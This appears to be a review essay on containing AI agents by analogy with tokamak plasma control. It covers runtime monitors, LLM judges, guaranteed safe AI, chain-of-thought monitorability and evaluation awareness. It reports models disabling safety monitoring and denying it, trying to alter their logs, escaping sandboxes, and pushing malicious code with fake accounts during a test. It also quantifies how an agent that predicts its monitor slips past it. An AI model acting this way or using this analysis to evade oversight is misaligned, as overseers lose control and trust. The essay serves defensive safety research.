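With Soteria, no model broke a rule in any of the 207 tasks. However, the monitor enforced the same written rules that the team used to count violations, and the team corrected some of these rules while auditing the results, so this result is weaker evidence than it appears. The improvement in success is better evidence that the plans help. The tasks in the last row are closest to a server agent's work. Without any protection, the agent completed 30.2% of them but broke rules in more than half of those it completed. With Soteria, it broke no rules but completed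 fewer tasks.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that blocking can also help an agent finish its work by preventing errors that would make the task impossible to complete. Small programs checked each action against the database and stopped some that would have silently corrupted records.

### Monitors that have to judge meaning

A coil current has a value that a sensor can measure. Whether a message reveals personal data, or whether an edit makes a program less secure, depends on meaning, so the monitor needs some form of judgement. Chen, Kang and Li (2025), in *ShieldAgent*, tried to make that judgement more systematic. Their system uses a language model to turn policy documents into logical rules, each with a learned weight. For every proposed action, it finds the relevant rules and uses models and other tools to decide whether each condition in them is true. It then allows the action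 only if

P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε,

where P scores how well each choice satisfies the weighted rules and ε is a threshold that users can adjust.

The researchers took the idea for ShieldAgent from barrier functions. A barrier function for a plasma uses a measured position and an equation of motion, while ShieldAgent relies on answers that may be wrong. It identified 90.1% of the rules that agents had broken and raised false alarms in 4.8% of cases. Each check took 31 to 34 seconds, so a server agent could run one before a few important actions but probably not at all 68 steps.

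Its effect on a working agent was more modest. On GitLab, a site for managing software projects, the share of completed tasks that followed the policies more than doubled, from 22.8% to 50.7%, but about half the completed tasks still broke a policy.

Ray compared 23 language-model judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of them harmful. Their AUCs ranged from 0.66 to 0.86. When Ray set thresholds intended to miss at most 5% of harmful instructions, every judge had to block every instruction. This was partly because each threshold was set using only about 17 harmful examples, and the method needs at least 19 to certify a 5% miss rate, however good the judge is.

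In a test with a live agent, one judge reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But it blocked 78% of the agent's actions, and task success fell from 25% to 18%. Blocking also changed what the agent tried next. In a paired comparison of 389 tasks, the judge prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only with it. Tether's figures come from replayed runs, so they may not fully predict how a live agent would behave.

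The text that a judge reads can also mislead it. When Ray added a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. A limit on coil current doesn't have this weakness, because a written claim can't change the current. Where possible, the software should therefore check approval in a separate record that the agent and outsiders can't edit. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses ordinary programs to check facts about the tools and a model's estimated probability for the rest. The threshold for that probability should be set as carefully as a disruption alarm's, since most alarms will be false if harmful actions are rare.

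### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of this design would establish safety before an AI system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that once AI systems become dangerous enough, their developers should have to demonstrate safety to standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Nora Ammann summarizes the proposal's three parts in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. A world model describes the effects of actions, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks that the AI's output meets the specification, within stated bounds.

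For example, in the simple model of a plasma's height described earlier, the equation of motion is the world model, the requirement to stay within 0.8R is the specification, and a computer can use the barrier condition to verify each command.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model for more complicated settings. Ammann replies that the model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the safe side. For example, it could give a correct upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature without predicting the exact value. Engineers can do the same for a plasma by assuming a growth rate above their best estimate, which gives a smaller recoverable set that remains valid for every lower rate.

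Tether applies the same principle to data. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing information from the first. This rule catches the transfers Tether can trace but causes false alarms, for example when a search program opens a secret file while looking for something else.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, objected in a comment on Ammann's post that advocates cite closed, well-understood settings to show that the method is feasible, but AI in general to show that it is needed. Hatfield-Dodds called the claim that useful safe-side models are feasible "risible" and asked for a working demonstration. Another commenter asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology to prevent an AI from manipulating people.

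Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, agreed that proofs about the inner workings of today's large networks are probably impractical. He suggested putting a "gatekeeper" between the network and the world instead. The AI would have to supply a proof for each proposed action, and a simple program would check the proof before letting the action through. For a machine that makes DNA, the gatekeeper could allow only sequences on a list approved by a safety board. This would avoid needing a complete model of biology, but the board would still have to make the hardest judgement, which is deciding which sequences are safe.

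Ammann also proposes monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a trusted backup if observations stop matching the model. Hatfield-Dodds argued that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. This objection is weaker, because the guarantee applies to the model, while the monitor checks whether the model still describes the world. Fusion engineers need both a guarantee and a monitor for the same reason.

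Tether and Soteria partly provide the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds wanted. Both verify useful properties, and Tether's team had a language model write the proofs. But those properties concern files, data flows and the order of actions. Neither system can prove that a message won't mislead its reader, so they don't answer the objection about psychology.

### Where the comparison with a tokamak breaks down

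Even an agent that makes mistakes without any strategy of its own is harder to contain than a plasma controller. One reason is that no validated equations predict how a company's systems will respond to a change. *SRE-Marathon* tests agents on faulty code and settings that pass basic checks before installation. It cites a study in which such faults caused 39.5% of serious incidents at a large cloud service. Engineers can rehearse a change on a copy of the company's servers, but the copy lacks real customers. Nelson and colleagues calculated how far SPARC's plasma may drift, but engineers can't calculate how far errors may spread before rollback stops working. They have to choose a threshold from experience, such as the share of failed payments that triggers a rollback.

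An agent with a command line can also write and run any program, whereas TCV's network could send only 19 voltages. A short list of approved commands would limit the agent's actions but remove much of the reason for using one. Broader rules take a long time to get right. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years to develop. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) suggests using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method from aviation. Engineers start with the losses they want to prevent and work out which interactions between parts of the system could cause them, even if no single part fails.

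A single software action can do all the damage at once. Deleting the shop's only copy of its orders takes one command, whereas losing the plasma took twenty, which left time for another controller to detect the problem. Rate limits and early warnings offer little protection against such an action because they depend on harm building up gradually. An irreversible action needs a check before it happens, and often a person's approval.

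Other actions are harmful only in combination. Suppose the shop has two payment servers, and the agent may take either offline for maintenance. If it takes both offline, nobody can pay. Tether's sensitivity labels wouldn't catch this because no confidential data has moved. A rule that one server must always be running would catch it, but someone has to anticipate the problem and write the rule. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested rules that cover whole sequences of actions. According to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), the generic versions of these rules also raised alarms in 29.3% of harmless runs. More specific rules can be more accurate, but they need more information about the task, and an attacker may be able to alter some of it.

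Finally, an agent's work may have no safe stopping point. A tokamak shutdown can be difficult, but it has a clear end, when no current or heat is left in the plasma. By contrast, suppose a monitor blocks the server agent halfway through moving customer orders to a new database. New orders are already going to the new database, but half the earlier ones are still in the old one. Reversing the move could lose new orders, freezing everything would stop sales, and letting the agent continue would mean trusting the system that the monitor just blocked.

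The company has to choose the stopping points before such a task begins and make sure the shop can run at each of them. A countdown like the ones in ITER's pulse-termination system could limit how long the agent has to reach the next point. If time ran out, software outside the model would revoke the agent's access and call an engineer.

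## What changes when the system can predict its monitor

The disruption predictor on EXL-50U gave a timely alarm for 42 of 51 disruptions. Engineers can use that figure to plan for later discharges only because the predictor's blind spots don't influence how a plasma fails. Whether the next disruption starts with a locked mode or a loss of vertical control depends on the physics, the condition of the wall and the operators' settings. An AI agent, however, can have information about its monitor and base its choices on that information.

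### What an average miss rate assumes

When failures come in several kinds, a monitor's overall miss rate is

M = Σₖ wₖmₖ,

where wₖ is the share of failures that are of kind k and mₖ is the share of that kind that the monitor misses. Suppose 90% of an agent's harmful actions involve deleting files, which the monitor misses 1% of the time, and 10% involve misleading messages, which it misses 41% of the time. The overall miss rate is 5%. If the agent stops deleting files and only sends misleading messages, the rate rises to 41%, although the monitor is exactly as good as before.

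Developers have few real examples of harmful agent activity before they release a model, so they test monitors on invented ones. A 2026 paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. Nobody yet knows how to show that invented attacks resemble the harm that agents would do in real use. The 18% miss rate on EXL-50U, by contrast, was measured on real disruptions.

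### Blind faults, trained evasion and anticipation

A fault is blind to the monitor if nothing about the monitor influenced it, as when a sensor sticks or a server agent misreads a log and deletes the wrong folder. Monitors still miss blind faults, usually because they don't cover the place where the fault occurs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four because it left out a set of runs that also had internet access. A later search used a simple scan to pick 9.2 million transcripts out of about 481 million for Claude to review, and found no further case as serious.

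A search on that scale is strong evidence against blind faults, because an agent with such a fault keeps the same record no matter who will read it. It is weaker evidence that the agent isn't leaving things out of the record.

Training can also teach an agent to avoid a monitor that it has no information about. The tearing-mode controller on DIII-D carried a mild version of this risk, since its reward included the predictor's output. In language models, the main concern is chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, which monitors read for signs of harmful plans. If training penalises certain content in this text, a model can avoid the penalty by leaving out the words and keeping the behaviour. Davies and Bearman (2026) warn developers about this pressure in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

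*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways developers can apply this pressure unintentionally. They may let the grading software see the reasoning. Even if they don't, the same network writes both the reasoning and the graded answer, so training the answer can change the reasoning too. The paper adds a new cause, which is rewards that don't match what the developers wanted. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed that it had exposed written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot".

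Experiments support this concern and suggest a remedy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) studied three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, in one case because of training against a monitor. They added a training stage that rewarded reasoning for carrying information about the model's output. The reward used no monitor, so it gave the model nothing new to evade. Monitoring improved for all three.

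An agent anticipates its monitor if it represents what the monitor can detect and uses that to choose its actions. Engineers could distinguish this from evasion learned in training by changing the monitor, or what they tell the agent about it. A policy that learned evasion in training would keep evading the old monitor, but an anticipating agent would adapt to the change.

There is already some evidence that agents respond to information about their monitors. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told they were being monitored, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The missing text might not have revealed anything harmful. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company's coding agents have also switched off safety monitoring during routine work, and that one denied having done so. The cause is still unknown.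 An agent could disable a monitor because it was slowing down the task, without predicting any of the monitor's verdicts. Neither finding shows that an agent worked out which harmful actions its monitor would miss.

The evidence is therefore strongest for blind faults, which happen in every plant. Trained evasion has experimental support. Agents show signs of some of the abilities needed for anticipation, but there is much less evidence that they combine these abilities to do harm.

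### Choosing among twenty options

Suppose a monitor flags each harmful option with a probability of 95%. An agent that picks an option without regard to the monitor gets past it 5% of the time. Now give the agent 20 options with independent outcomes and perfect knowledge of which ones would pass. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The monitor's detection rate on each option is still 95%. Improving the monitor or limiting the options reduces the chance that at least one option gets past it. At 99% detection, that chance is 18% with 20 options, but it is back to 63% with 100. Keeping it below 5% with 20 options would require a detection rate of about 99.74%.

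The chance that at least one option passes the monitor depends heavily on how independent the options are. If they are 20 wordings of the same command, and the monitor either recognises the command or doesn't, they all pass or fail together and the chance is only 5%. If they fall into four groups of five, with the same outcome within each group, it is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An agent that can write any program has an enormous number of options in principle, but many would be near copies of one another. Correlation makes it less likely that any option passes, but when one option in a group does, all of them do, so the agent could use the same gap repeatedly.

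The agent's knowledge of the monitor also matters. Suppose it correctly recognises every option that would pass, but mistakes a fraction e of the others for safe ones. The chance that an option it believes will pass really does is

0.05/(0.05 + 0.95e).

In the table, the agent picks at random among the options it believes will pass and does nothing if there are none.

| Flagged options that the agent mistakes for safe | Agent acts | Agent gets past the monitor | Monitor catches it |
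|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (no useful knowledge) | 100% | 5% | 95% |
| 10% | 96% | 33% | 63% |
| 2% | 76% | 55% | 21% |
| None (perfect knowledge) | 64% | 64% | 0% |

An agent that wrongly predicts that the monitor will miss a tenth of the options it actually flags would be caught in about two-thirds of its attempts. Real gaps in the monitor are rare, so most of the gaps the agent predicts are false, just as most disruption alarms are false when disruptions are rare. An agent therefore gains much less from predicting the monitor fairly well than from predicting it almost perfectly. Even so, an agent with a 10% error rate gets past the monitor more than six times as often as one that ignores it.

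### How much monitors can still read

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. For an agent's written reasoning, Davies and Bearman break this down into five conditions:

1. The model has to write down its reasoning, and need to do so for complex tasks.
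2. People have to be able to read it.
3. It has to match the computation that produced the action.
4. The monitor has to catch the harmful behaviour that the text reveals.
5. Reading the text has to catch more than checking the actions alone.

Monitoring depends on all of the conditions, so it can fail if any one of them isn't met. Even a perfectly legible account helps little if it leaves out the important part of the model's work.

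Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. AISI gave them mathematics problems and told them not to show their working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6. OpenAI disclosed a substantial drop in how well people can monitor the model through its reasoning, and Google said its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible. Davies and Bearman found that none of the three leading American developers reports on all five conditions, though at least one of them has reported on each condition.

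Models can become harder to monitor through their written reasoning even if no one trains them to hide things. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predicted text better after their initial training could do more without written reasoning. Some changes to the network's design also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could give a model more control over what it wrote. The researchers call the ability to work without written reasoning and the ability to control it imperfect measures of monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gathers further evidence for the link between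 text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

Monitors that check only actions have also become less effective. AISI told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so escapes without an alarm made up at most about 16% of all its runs. The tested model was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards.

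Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than they expected. But AISI finds monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning. In the sandbox tests, monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

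In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. This figure doesn't measure whether its behaviour changed, because a model may raise the possibility and reject it, or accept it and carry on exactly as before. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) separates evaluation awareness, recognising a test, from evaluation invariance, behaving the same way whether or not the model recognises one.

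A simple model shows why the difference matters. Let r be the share of test runs in which the agent believes it is in a test, h₁ its rate of harmful behaviour in those runs and h₂ its rate in the others. The tests then measure

H = rh₁ + (1 − r)h₂.

Suppose the agent recognizes 96% of tests (r) and misbehaves in 0.2% of all tests (H). If recognizing a test doesn't change its behavior, it also misbehaves 0.2% of the time in real use. If it never misbehaves when it believes it is being tested, its misbehavior rate when it doesn't believe so (h₂) is 0.2%/0.04, or 5%. The same test result fits both agents. Testers can tell them apart by reducing r, or they can try to measure h₂ and the rate when the agent believes it is being tested (h₁) separately.

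Anthropic has published some evidence on whether recognising a test affects a model's choices. It scored transcripts from its own audits using tools that examine a model's internal states. The scores indicated that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic said little about how much the behaviour changed, or whether it became better or worse. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

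Suspecting a test can make a model behave better or worse. Bharadwaj summarises work by AISI and the company Goodfire in which newer openly available models mentioned more often that they might be in a test, which made them look safer than they were. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, while reasoning that the people it was targeting weren't real. The maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

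Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Its written belief that the targets were simulated was therefore a poor guide to what caused its behaviour. The researchers advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model reasons that the situation is simulated.

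Good behaviour is harder to interpret when a system may know it is being tested. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or greater awareness of being tested. If it comes from awareness, it may not carry over to ordinary use.

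Long test histories are much weaker evidence of safety for the same reason. By the rule given earlier for clean discharges, 1,000 test runs without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If the agent considered in 960 of those runs that it might be in a test, and testers cautiously count only the other 40, the bound rises to 7%. That is probably too high, since many of the 960 runs may well show normal behaviour. But it could also be too low, because an agent can recognise a test without mentioning it.

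This problem affects tests of the agent much more than tests of the equipment around it. A circuit breaker opens or sticks the same way whether the trip is a drill or an emergency. Forced trips and handovers therefore remain good evidence about the hardware, even if nobody can trust the agent's record.

### Which protections survive

Protections that assume the worst permitted command are the most reliable. The deadline of ln 2/g for taking over from a faulty plasma controller assumes that the controller pushes at full strength in the wrong direction until the takeover, so it would still hold if the controller were trying to lose the plasma. The table applies the same reasoning to the parts of an agent's envelope.

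| Protection | What it depends on | Against an agent that anticipates its monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and spending | A complete list of routes, and settings the agent can't change | Holds while both are true |
| Fallback triggered by measured effects | Measurements the agent can't alter, and harm that builds up slowly enough | Holds while both are true |
| Interlock with a countdown | Its own clock and the power to revoke access | Holds |
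| Monitor that judges intent | Harmful actions that resemble those in its tests | Weakens |
| Record of clean tests | The same behaviour in tests and in use | Weakens |

A limit that removes an ability doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent intends. If the shop's server agent has no access to customer records, it can't leak them by accident or on purpose. Writing about the July incident, AISI (2026) likewise concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

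But the limit has to cover every route. Suppose an agent has 200 ways to send data out of a company and engineers have closed 199. A fault that triggers a route at random would hit the open one 0.5% of the time, so the limit looks excellent in ordinary use. An agent that looks for the open route may find it every time. A magnet controller's wiring determines the full list of routes, but nothing comparable does so for a command line, and even Tether had untracked routes at first.

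A stated limit may also not be enforced. In the four Anthropic incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. Engineers can guard against this by trying to make a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox before each run. This test is the software counterpart of a forced trip, and the agent's behaviour does not affect the result.

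A limit also fails if the agent can change it. 凤凰网 reports that some of OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, though what they were doing was still visible in their written reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no evidence that any had succeeded in tampering with that reasoning. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) recommends treating everything an agent produces as untrusted input, and protecting the systems that record and display it as carefully as any other critical security equipment. At a minimum, the agent's account should not have permission to edit its logs or the monitor's settings.

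Removing abilities can make testing harder. AISI had given agents internet access in its security tests so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. After the July incident, it paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered its test design, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. A closed environment is safer, but it may be less realistic, which makes it easier for a model to detect that it is being tested.

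Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that companies have been quick to lock down their systems, but that nobody can contain what they can't detect. This is a good reason to keep monitors even if an agent can partly predict them, because they may reveal a route that the engineers didn't list. If a monitor misses an action, a limit may still stop it.

Random audits still work when an agent can choose actions that its monitor is likely to miss. Suppose people pick 10% of the agent's actions at random after they happen and examine them thoroughly. If the examination reliably recognises harm, a harmful action has a 10% chance of being discovered, however many alternatives the agent had. That chance is low, but the agent can't reduce it by studying how the actions are picked. Because audits find harm only after the fact, they suit actions that the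 company can still undo.

### Why anticipation may be difficult in practice

The example with 20 options assumes the agent has abilities that current models may lack. Rein thinks current AI systems are still relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour from human reviewers, because recent incidents left plenty of evidence in written reasoning and logs. In an OpenAI case Rein cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The response was slower, and the run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

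Some of the reassuring evidence is quickly becoming outdated. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning, and that longer thinking and more training after the initial stage made them worse at it. By November, Wang, Low and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning can increase this control. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still struggle to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so its results don't show how often models do it unprompted.

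The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report relies partly on a similar judgement about present abilities. Its first claim is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic also acknowledges that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes, and that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. This kind of argument needs new evidence for each stronger model. Outside scrutiny of it has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this part of the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but their review was fairly light and based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but made no redactions.

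Independent monitors make the agent's task much harder. If two monitors each catch 95% of harmful options, only 0.25% of those options pass both, and the chance that at least one of 20 passes falls from 64% to 5%. If the monitors share a tenth of their failures, as in the earlier common-cause example, that chance is about 13%. The agent also has to predict both monitors correctly. Suppose it wrongly expects 2% of the options that would be flagged to pass. With one monitor, about 72% of the harmful options it expects to pass would do so. With two, only 11% would, so the agent would be caught in roughly eight of every nine attempts.

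OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with several layers, including probes that read a model's internal activity, a model that reviews its work, an agent that investigates and a human response. Because a probe and a text reviewer use different evidence, their failures should be less alike than those of two text reviewers, though they aren't guaranteed to be independent. If the reviewing model comes from the same family as the monitored model, the two may miss the same problems, and the monitored model may be unusually good at predicting the reviewer's verdicts.

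Mistakes also add up if one detection is enough to end the agent's access. Against a single monitor, the agent with the 2% error rate is caught in 21% of its opportunities, so it has about a 90% chance of being caught at least once in ten opportunities. But it has a 55% chance of getting past the monitor on the first one. Eventual detection therefore protects the online shop well against small, repeated thefts but poorly against deletion of its only copy of the orders.
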